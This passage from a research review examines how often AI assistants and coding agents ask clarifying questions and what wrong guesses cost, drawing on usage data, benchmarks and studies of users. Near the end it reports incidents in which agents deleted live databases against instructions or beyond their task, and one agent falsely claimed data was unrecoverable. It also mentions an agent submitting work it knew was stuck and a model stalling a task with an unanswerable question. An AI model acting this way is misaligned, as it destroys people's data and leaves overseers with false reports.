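Experienced users also turn off permission prompts more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The most experienced users still supervised Claude, interrupting it in 9% of turns. Some of the change may reflect Claude Code's default settings, which require approval for each action until the user changes them. Somebody tired of approving commands may still want the agent to ask what the program is for.

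### A different answer from outside the company

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to let a tool log their work in public repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. This is the opposite of Anthropic's finding that Claude asks more often than people interrupt.

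Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising. Their volunteers are early adopters working on open-source projects, so their requests may differ from the average customer's. The two teams may also have counted different things, since Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes requests for passwords and test results. Until somebody applies both methods to the same sessions, it's hard to say which figure better describes Claude Code.

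Users in this dataset also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. This suggests that users do much of the elicitation themselves, after the agent has acted, though not every case means the agent misread the request. A report that the program crashed usually points to a bug, and some people would rather correct a draft than write a specification.

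### Misunderstandings in ordinary chats

The best large-scale evidence on chat assistants is about how often conversations go wrong. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, its tool for summarising conversations in bulk, and gave the Stanford team grouped results.

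The team found friction in 49.7% of conversations. By friction they mean anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal, including the assistant's mistakes, which is broader than the effort a product imposes. These were the main sources:

| Source of the trouble | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| The user said too little and the model misread the request | 42.0% |
| The model lacked the ability | 28.5% |
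| The user said too little | 18.8% |
| The model made something up | 8.3% |

In about 21% of all conversations, the user left something out and the model misread the request. Adding the cases that the analysis attributes to the user alone brings the total to about 30%.

Many of these were probably missed chances to ask, but the figures aren't a count of wrong guesses. Shao and colleagues include "clarification loops" in their definition of friction, so an assistant that asked several good questions in a row might have raised the total. The labelling model also read each conversation to the end, and a request is easy to call vague once the answer has missed the point. If Claude correctly guessed what a vague request meant, the request would cause no friction and wouldn't be counted.

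The team also did little to check the labels. For each feature, they compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations from a public dataset. Agreement started at 56%, and they rewrote the model's instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. This is only weak evidence that the labels are accurate for the other quarter of a million conversations.

Still, a wrong guess in a chat is often easy to fix. Users corrected the misunderstanding or supplied what was missing in about half of the conversations with friction, and 62% of those repairs ended productively. The assistant has more reason to ask when the stakes are high, partly because users add little detail to compensate. Their requests for high-stakes tasks, such as contracts and regulatory filings, were only 1.21 times as specific as their requests for trivial ones.

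### Tests with known gaps

Researchers can leave a request unclear on purpose and see whether a model asks about it. For *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) built 6,120 short dialogues that open with an ambiguous request. They had ten models choose at each turn whether to ask or answer, and concluded that the models ask too little and that the problem gets worse as a dialogue goes on.

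Asking was always right on the opening request, but the models asked 77% of the time on average, ranging from 53% for Llama 3.1 8B to 89% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked somewhat too little even though the test presented asking as an option. A simulated user then replied. The model was supposed to ask again if the request was still unclear because the reply was vague, off-topic, contradictory or false, and to answer if the reply was precise or the user refused to say more. The figures show how often each model correctly asked or answered.

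| Model | Asks again when the request is still unclear | Answers after a precise reply | Answers after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 41% |
| o3 | 68% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 49% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 97% | 73% |
| Average of all ten | 78% | 66% | 44% |

These results point towards over-asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question 63% of the time after the user had already answered precisely, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept questioning 85% of the users who had refused to say more. Qwen2.5-7B asked too little, usually answering whether or not it had the information.

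The reported decline over the course of a dialogue may come from the scoring. GPT-4.1 scored 77.7% on the first turn and was right 72.1% of the time after the first reply. Multiplying the two gives 56.0%, close to the second-turn score of 56.9% that Luo and colleagues report. For all ten models, the product is within a point of the reported score. We would expect this if a model had to get both turns right to score, and scores would then fall even if the model's judgement stayed the same.

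Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, penalise both errors in a single score. Their team at Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, took 300 database and software tasks and gave each a few gaps that an agent can't fill by searching or guessing. The agent could put questions to a simulated human. Recall is the share of gaps it asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that addressed a gap. The score combines them:

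Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

| Model | Recall, database | Precision, database | Recall, software | Precision, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
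| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The two GPT models missed about three-quarters or more of the gaps. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the gaps, and about three-quarters of the questions it asked were off target, so it under-asked and over-asked on the same tasks. In 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

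Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it could read the description of a database task but not open the database. An assistant can often ask about the goal at the start, but some useful questions have to wait until it has begun the work.

Trinh and colleagues made every gap in their test essential and impossible to guess, so guessing was never the right choice. But real requests leave out many details that have a sensible default. The low recall is good evidence that these agents miss important gaps, but it doesn't show that they ask too little in ordinary work.

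*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is clear, and the agent should do it. The other has a single change that makes going ahead wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always holds back gets no pair completely right.

Across 17 models, agents were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7% when it should act and 43.6% when it should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

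Only some of these pairs concern intent, because in others the change is a broken tool or an emerging risk. Where the change made the requested action ambiguous, the best model, GLM-5, got both tasks right in 53.3% of pairs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 33.3%. The agents were also no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than with tasks that only called for a report. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of the reporting tasks. That conflicts with the decision rule, under which less doubt is enough to justify a question before an action that can't be undone.

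AI companies have already replaced many of the models in these tests. By November 2026, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 and Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2, and none of the three tests covers either model. More recent research suggests that the problem persisted. *CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that coding agents often fail to ask necessary questions when the model decides whether to ask.

### A question no user could answer

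One of the newest models has drawn the opposite complaint. Willison (2026) quotes a letter that Theo Browne sent OpenAI after trying GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Browne had told the agent to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours in, it stopped, said it was "blocked," and asked which of two file names one of its own internal reviewers used for video clips. Browne complained that the model asked such questions at random during long tasks, and that a user couldn't possibly understand them.

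Browne could not have known the right file name, so the question was useless, and work stopped while the agent waited for an answer.

Browne's request left out choices a user could have made, such as the level's setting, length and difficulty. Browne doesn't mention whether the agent asked about those. If it didn't, it asked both too little and too much in the same session. This is one anecdote about a pre-release model, so it can't show how common such interruptions are, but it is a good reason not to treat every additional question as an improvement.

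### Why a question rate can't settle the matter

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 turns contain a gap worth asking about, and two agents each ask 30 questions over those 1,000 turns. Both have a question rate of 3%, about the same as Claude Code's in the *SWE-chat* data. If 28 of the first agent's questions are about those gaps but only 3 of the second's are, the first serves its users much better. If only 10 turns in 1,000 contained such a gap, any agent with that rate would ask at least 20 needless questions.

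How often an assistant should ask questions depends on how often requests are unclear and how serious mistakes are. It should ask less as it gets better at looking things up and faster at redoing work, and more as people give it longer tasks. If a company's assistant asks fewer questions every year, the cause could be commercial pressure or less need to ask.

Users also leave many decisions to the agent on purpose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude is probably right not to ask about most decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change. It is more worrying that Claude made about 30% of the decisions about what to do. Sometimes the user had no preference, but in other cases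 the user may never have learned that there was a choice.

Even a count of real questions can mislead, because an agent that keeps asking whether it may finish will appear inquisitive. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) counted 35 structured questions from the agent to its user in the Claude Code sessions from one programming project. Of these, 24 included an option to accept the work as it stood or to stop.

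### Data that could reveal commercial pressure

To detect commercial pressure, researchers would have to separate a company's choices from changes in its users, their tasks and the underlying models. One way is to write pairs of clear and unclear requests, as Liu and colleagues did, and run the same pairs on every new release. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tracks other behaviours this way, such as whether models give in to pressure, for a few dollars per model or less.

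The tests would have to run in the products people use, because the software around a model can change its behaviour. In one of Parikh's tests, users insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six cases in Google's coding tool, and in all six in another company's tool. The researchers would also need new requests each time, since companies may train on public ones.

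Some evidence on trends exists, but it is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back, while Claude and Gemini got better at holding back. If commercial pressure affected every company equally, we would expect their models to move in the same direction. However, the Claude comparison runs from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, and the Gemini one from Flash to Pro, so the improvement may come from larger models rather than newer ones.

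Fixed tests can't show how often real requests are unclear, so researchers would also need usage records. Each session's record would have to include the date, product, pricing plan, model version, system prompt and type of task. It would also have to include whether the assistant asked a clarifying question, whether the question was useful, and how much rework followed when it didn't ask.

A repeat run costs the company money on a flat subscription but brings in revenue when customers pay by the token. If the same model, given similar tasks, asked fewer useful questions under per-token pricing, and users there did more rework, commercial pressure would be a plausible explanation. A difference between plans wouldn't be enough without comparing similar tasks, because people on expensive plans probably bring harder work.

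Changes to a model's instructions at known dates would also help. The conversations that Shao and colleagues studied took place while Anthropic's April system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 included an instruction to ask questions at the start only if a request was unanswerable. Anthropic later removed that instruction. Researchers could compare how often the model misread requests before and after the removal. To account for other changes, they could make the same comparison for a model whose instructions stayed the same. This would measure the instruction's effect but would not show why Anthropic wrote it.

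Small changes take a lot of data to detect. Researchers would need about 17,000 turns from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the question rate from 3% of turns to 2.5%, and more if many of the turns came from the same people. The *SWE-chat* collection, with over 229,000 prompts and still growing, is big enough to track Claude Code's overall rate, but it covers only volunteers. Anthropic analysed 500,000 sessions for its February study, and it knows which plan each customer is on.

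## What does a wrong assumption cost when an agent acts on it?

When an agent should have asked but didn't, it does harm only if it guessed wrong and someone has to deal with the consequences. Researchers can measure part of that harm by taking a task with a known correct result and removing some information from the request.

They usually run the agent in three ways. It gets the complete request, or a shortened request with no chance to ask, or the shortened request plus a simulated user who knows what is missing. The drop from the first to the second is the cost of the missing information. The three results together show how much of that cost a chance to ask recovers:

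share recovered = (success with questions − success without) / (success with the full request − success without)

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time with the full request, 50% with a short version, and 70% with the short version when it can ask questions, then asking recovers half of the 40 percentage points lost by shortening the request.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to 500 bug reports from SWE-bench. GPT-4o shortened each report, and a second GPT-4o played the user, answering only from the original. Agents fixed up to 74% more bugs when they asked questions than when they guessed. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

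The agents asked questions because the prompt required it, and hardly ever did otherwise. In a later test, Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing even when told in the prompt that questions were critical to success. The answers made Sonnet 4 right more often but didn't save it any work. It took 75 steps on average when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

The shortened reports were also vaguer than most real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that people who write incomplete bug reports tend to include error messages and bits of code, which GPT-4o had cut from the shortened reports. So the experiment probably overstates the harm a typical vague report does. This is hard to avoid because a naturally vague report has no complete version to compare it with.

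### Which missing details matter

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built 285 incomplete versions of long tasks from three benchmarks. A model split each request into pieces and estimated, for each piece, how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could work out the right one. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces. In one example, the original request was for each employee's total earnings, based on an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The shortened version still names both files and the columns of the result but omits the calculation.

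Deleting a detail sometimes leaves a clear request for a different task. "Find all users" is clear even if the original request was for users aged 18 to 34, so the researchers tried to filter such cases out. The figures below are averages across models, and an agent counts as successful if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark | Full request | Information missing | Information missing, agent can ask | Share of loss recovered |
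|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |

The averages don't show how much the models differed. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and did not improve.

The full-request scores in the first column are somewhat inflated. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that certain models had already solved, so those models score exactly 100% on full requests in MCP-Atlas. Some of these successes were presumably lucky, and a second run on the same complete requests would probably have scored lower, so part of the apparent loss isn't due to missing information.

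The more useful result comes from sorting the gaps by what happened in trial runs. The researchers called a gap critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if agents reliably worked out what was missing. These are the averages of the five models on MCP-Atlas:

| Kind of gap | Number of tasks | Full request | Information missing | Agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
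| Critical | 50 | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 30 | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 20 | 97% | 94% | 94% |

The 10% success rate is expected, since the researchers put a gap in that row because agents had failed on it. Asking raised success only to 63%, even though the simulated user knew everything that was missing. For benign gaps, asking made no difference on average.

A vague phrase can hurt an agent's performance more than a missing detail. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 30% of the time when a detail was left out, but 19% when it was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file". Perhaps the vague phrase gives the agent something to act on and makes the gap harder to notice.

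Pu and colleagues also tested telling the model how willing the user was to answer questions, as companies can in a system prompt. Without such an instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, and being able to ask raised the share of each task it completed by 23.3 percentage points. When the prompt described a very busy user whom Claude should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and the gain shrank to 16.7 points. With this instruction, Claude asked 62 fewer questions and lost the equivalent of about 20 completed tasks over 300 runs.

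Encouraging Claude to ask questions had a much smaller effect. When the prompt described a user waiting to answer, Claude asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The 80 extra questions added only 2.3 points, so Claude was already asking most of the questions that helped.

### The decision rule with measured figures

The MCP-Atlas averages give the chance of a wrong guess and the share of wrong guesses that an answer corrects, which are two of the numbers in the rule for asking. Suppose a failed task uses up 20 minutes of the user's time and a question uses up 2.

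For a critical gap, the guess fails 90% of the time and asking prevents about 58% of the failures. Asking saves 0.90 × 0.58 × 20 = 10.4 minutes, so the agent should ask. For a divergent gap, asking saves 0.35 × 0.21 × 20 = 1.5 minutes, which isn't quite enough to justify the question. For a benign gap, asking saves nothing. If a failure wasted an hour, asking about a divergent gap would save 4.4 minutes, and the agent should ask there too.

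The agent doesn't know in advance which kind of gap it faces, so the value of asking depends on how common each kind is. Pu and colleagues chose to make half of the MCP-Atlas gaps critical, and with their mix, asking about every gap would save 5.7 minutes on average. If only 5% of gaps in ordinary work were critical, 15% were divergent and 80% were benign, the average saving would drop to 0.7 minutes, and an agent that asked about everything would waste its users' time. It would need to tell the critical gaps from the rest, which is much harder than noticing that something is missing.

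The savings are uncertain for two reasons. First, a task counts as a success if any of three attempts succeeds, while most users run an agent once. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, asking about a critical gap would raise the success rate of a single run from about 4% to 28% and save about 5 minutes. Second, a pass-or-fail test counts all failures equally. In one of the paper's examples, the full request gives an exact shade of blue for the top row of a spreadsheet. An agent that doesn't know the shade will almost certainly pick a different one, but a user who cares can change it in seconds. That failure counts as much as a payroll with the wrong totals, which could take days to fix.

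More of the cost falls on the user than on whoever pays for the computing. Gulati and colleagues spent about $4,200 on 6,348 runs drawn from the same tasks, or 66 cents a run. Twenty minutes of a user's time is worth $10 at $30 an hour. So when a question about a critical gap saves the user $5.20 on average, it saves about 34 cents in repeated computing. A company that paid for the second run and counted only that cost would still have a reason to ask, but it would save about a fifteenth as much as the user.

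### Facts that change the plan

Most tests can't check exactly whether an agent asked about something that would change its decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent gets a short request and some outdated records. An operator, played by a person or a model, knows the current facts. Because the tasks are mathematical optimization problems, software can find the best plan and score any other plan against it.

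In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same whether or not the agent knows it. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin, and they included twins to see whether agents could distinguish them from facts that change the plan.

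They define the value of a fact h as the loss that remains possible even with the safest plan an agent could choose without knowing h:

value of h = min over plans x of max{loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true}

A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. Unlike the value of information described earlier, this measure is based on the worst case and doesn't require probabilities.

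This measure gives sensible answers where intuition might not. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but knowing it has zero value because the best blend stays the same. Knowing the true price of maltose has a value of 0.093 because that price changes the best blend.

The main test used a simulated operator, and the agents could revise a rejected plan twice.

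| Model | Questions per task | First plan can't be carried out | Loss of first plan | Loss of first plan with all facts given | Loss after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

When the request included all the facts, only 5% to 28% of first plans were impossible to carry out, so these models can mostly solve the problem when it is fully stated.

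The models were poor at choosing what to ask. Before their first plan, the three that asked regularly had learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small preference for facts that mattered disappeared on the 17 largest tasks that could be solved exactly. There, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

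The failure rates would probably be lower in a real office. The operator answers only questions about specific things, so asking "Any other constraints?" gets the agent no useful information. A real dispatcher would probably reply that vehicle 1 has to be back by ten. Tang and colleagues also picked hidden facts that would spoil a plan made without knowing them. But neither choice explains why the agents learned about the twins almost as often.

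Revisions repaired much of the damage. On the small and medium-sized tasks, the three models that asked regularly ended with average losses of 0.13 or less. In practice, revision would work only if someone spotted the problem before the vehicles left.

### How simulated users differ from people

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. People often said only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user, a model with simple instructions to play the operator, left out the correcting fact in 7% of such replies.

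It would be natural to conclude that simulated users make agents look better than they are. The results only partly agree:

| | Operator is a person | Operator is an ordinary simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| First plan can't be carried out | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Final plan can't be carried out | 7.6% | 6.1% |

Agents did better at first with people than with the simulated user. People gave slightly more facts per reply (1.36 against 1.24), which may be part of the reason. The simulated user helped more only after a mistake, when it told the agent what to fix. Even the human sessions were easier than real work in one respect, because the participants had the hidden facts on the screen and could see whether each plan would work.

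Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users led researchers to underestimate agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately hard ones. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 real participants, in which many simulators created an "easy mode" by being too polite and forgiving.

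A simulated user that forgives too easily is a particular problem when the harm from a wrong guess depends on what the user will accept. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a person who wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. In replays with a simulated user, one agent delivered files and another delivered only prompts for making them. The simulated user was about equally pleased with both, so a test that relied on its approval would have missed the second agent's failure.

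LHAW and Ambig-SWE avoid this by checking the final result instead of asking the simulated user's opinion. Their estimates of how much agents recover by asking clarifying questions are still likely too high for people who don't know the missing detail or don't want to type it, and could be too low for people who volunteer unrequested details.

### When the answer comes late

Gulati and colleagues' explanation for why information about the goal loses its value so early is that the agent commits itself as it works. If C(t) is the fraction of its actions up to time t that depended on the missing detail, the value of learning the detail at that point has an upper limit:

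value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Suppose an agent can't undo its work. If 60% of the work so far rests on a guess about the goal, learning the true goal can be at most 40% as valuable as it was at the start.

In one task, the user wanted a file for spreadsheet analysis but didn't name the format. All three models chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, but the user wanted CSV, a plain table. When the models were told this early, they produced a CSV file from the start. When they were told halfway through, two of the three had to throw away three to five actions. By the time they were told 90% of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

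The paper's abstract also states that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The detailed results mostly contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at 90% of the run succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. For missing input data, the figures were 75% and 63%. Late answers were most clearly harmful for missing input data on MCP-Atlas, but the samples there are small enough that this could be chance. An agent that realises late in a programming task that it has guessed at something should therefore still ask. Late answers may have helped more in programming tasks because code is fairly easy to edit.

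Agents waste work when answers come late. On TheAgentCompany, a fully informed agent would have skipped none of the actions taken before an answer that came 10% of the way through the run, but 22% of those taken before an answer that came at 90%. Some of the skippable actions may have been useful exploration, so the true waste is probably lower.

When the models could choose when to ask questions on the same office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of 100 sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, at the halfway point on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Yet GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, against 11% for Claude, so asking more often and slightly earlier was not enough to ensure success.

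### Well-sourced reports that answer another question

When an agent writes a report, a wrong guess can be hard to see. Wen and colleagues compared how three deep research agents answered complete and shortened versions of questions from three benchmarks. A judge model scored every answer against what the complete question required.

With all the important details gone, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. The reports covered something different than before, but the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly.

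One question was about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery with the drug tranexamic acid, inhaled as a mist. When the question didn't mention tonsil surgery, the agent wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A doctor would notice the mistake at once, but a reader who didn't know the subject might miss it, especially with citations throughout the answer.

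Other details did not matter. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about eczema, the agent still covered severe cases and kept a perfect score. In another case, the score rose after they replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent".

Wen and colleagues sorted the responses by how the agent handled the gap. These are the ranges across the three benchmarks for the questions with the most removed:

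| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The agents seldom asked questions, but the experiment didn't reward asking, because nobody was there to answer. A response that only asks a question contains none of the content the judge was looking for. If Wen and colleagues scored those responses like the others, some of GPT-5.4's apparent loss came from asking questions when that was the sensible thing to do.

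Unlike the agent, the judge also knew what the original question had asked. A real user who typed the vague version might have been content with a broader report. The scores measure the loss to a person who had the complete question in mind but didn't write it down.

### Agents with access to live systems

A disappointing report wastes the reader's time, but an agent that manages a company's computers can delete things. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as removing an old branch of a project's code or restarting a service. They worded each task in 32 ways, from exact to very vague, and turned off permission prompts. Software then checked what the agent had changed.

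Leaving out the name of the thing to change did the most damage. When the instruction identified it exactly, the agent did what the user wanted and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction could have meant several things ("the old one"), the figure was 9%, and in 75% of those runs the agent changed something it shouldn't have. Vague wording about the action did less harm, presumably because a unique target leaves less room for error.

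Higher stakes barely changed how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared or live system. The stakes had similarly little effect on the agents in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Ji and colleagues report in their summary that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs the figure was 27% to 46%, which is still a lot for agents whose commands nobody checks. Some of these crossings had little to do with a vague target, because agents went further than necessary in 31% of the runs where they acted on an exactly named one. The experiment used fairly small models. It also had no user available to answer questions, so it measures the harm from guessing but not how much of that harm asking would prevent.

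The software around the model greatly affected how often it asked for clarification. The same OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own coding tool and in 11% in another tool, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI's tool gives the model an explicit way to ask the user a question. If so, a company could get its agents to ask more questions without retraining them.

Real losses show why the kind of mistake an agent makes matters. According to Ji and colleagues, a coding agent in the 2026 PocketOS incident was working on a task in a staging environment (a copy of a system that developers use for testing) when it deleted the company's live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them. Ji and colleagues blame an instruction that didn't enforce the boundary between the two systems. The agent seems to have guessed wrong about the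 target. Asking "Is this used only for testing?" might have prevented the deletion, though the agent might also have found the answer by checking.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, wrote publicly that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, which turned out to be false. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. A clarifying question would have added nothing, because Lemkin had already said what he wanted. The agent needed to obey the instruction or have no means of breaking it.

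In the same month, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, to move some files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each file it moved overwrote the one before. The agent understood the request but made an execution error by not checking whether its command had succeeded.

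Of the three cases, only PocketOS looks like a failure of elicitation, and even that is arguable. A permission prompt might have stopped the deletions at PocketOS and Replit if it had named the live database and someone had read the prompt. People often don't read permission prompts closely. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of them.

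## Do users want to be asked?

AI companies have a good reply to the charge that their assistants ask too little, which is that people don't like being questioned. If most users would rather see an attempt and correct it, an assistant that skips questions is serving them, even if it guesses wrong more often. Anthropic makes this claim directly when it says people want "not to be interviewed first." Researchers have studied for years how people deal with clarifying questions, first in search engines and more recently in AI assistants.

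### Questions above the search results

By 2020, Bing was showing a question above the usual results for some searches. Somebody looking for Windows downloads might see "What version of Windows are you looking for?" and up to five answers to click. People could easily ignore the question and use the results below it.

*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) examined 74.6 million occasions when Bing showed a clarifying question. It reports click rates only relative to the average, so we can tell which questions people used more often but not how many people wanted one. Questions that suit only certain searches, such as "Who are you shopping for?", had much higher click rates than stock questions such as "What would you like to know about…?" The gap between the best and worst wordings reached 500%.

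People also clicked about twice as often after searching for a topic with several sides as after typing a word with several meanings. Zamani and colleagues suggest this is because most people usually intend the same meaning of such a word, and the top results already cover it. This fits the rule for asking, since a question helps little when the guess is probably right.

In sessions where people used the question, signs of dissatisfaction, such as rephrasing a search within minutes, were 16.6% less common than in Bing sessions overall. This comparison overstates how much the questions helped, because the people who clicked were the ones who had found a question useful. Zamani and colleagues warn that the figure isn't fully representative.

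Controlled studies found that whether a clarifying question helps depends on its quality. Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, report that good questions improved people's search performance and satisfaction. Poor and middling questions did harm, so people may be better off with no question than with a mediocre one. Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, give "What song information are you looking for?" as an example of a poor question. They found that a good question could repair the damage from an earlier bad one, and that showing only good questions gave people more benefit for less effort.

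If a company tested an assistant that asked mediocre questions, it would therefore find that users disliked the questions, and it might wrongly conclude that users dislike being asked.

### How many questions people will answer

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, tested people's patience more severely. They had 53 people read the description of an Amazon product and then find it by telling a search system whether various features were relevant. After each answer, the system showed pictures of the 16 best matches. People answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, at about seven seconds each, or roughly 80 seconds in total. Most (77%) said they stopped because they had found the product, and 14% because they were tired.

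The system in that test secretly corrected people's mistakes. Another 48 people used a system that accepted their answers without correcting them, and they answered 21 questions on average. Only 38% stopped because they had found the product, while 34% stopped because they got tired. The share who called the system helpful was 66%, compared with 84% in the test with corrections.

This isn't strong evidence that a busy manager would put up with 11 questions, because the participants were crowd workers paid just to answer, and they could watch the pictures improve as they went. They also gave the wrong answer 12% to 17% of the time, even though they had just read the description.

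That matters for the decision rule, because its simple version doesn't account for wrong answers. Excluding "not sure" replies, about 13% of the answers given to the system that treated every answer as correct were wrong. An assistant whose own guess was right 90% of the time would do better to ignore answers with that error rate.

### Asking first compared with answering at once

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the companies' defence on a modern assistant. In the study, 180 people each worked through three scenarios with an AI assistant, making everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a night in New York. The assistant asked half the people two multiple-choice questions before it answered, and answered the other half at once.

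People who had been asked were slightly more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt it understood their needs better (5.4 versus 4.9). They rated the two questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and few thought answering took much extra effort. They also asked for changes based on taste less often (11% of cases versus 19%).

This counts against the idea that people generally resent being asked, but it doesn't quite refute the companies' defence, which is that people prefer an attempt they can correct. A fair test would have to let people correct the attempt, and nobody here got a revised answer after requesting a change. Each person also saw only one kind of assistant, so nobody chose between them, and the researchers had screened out weak questions.

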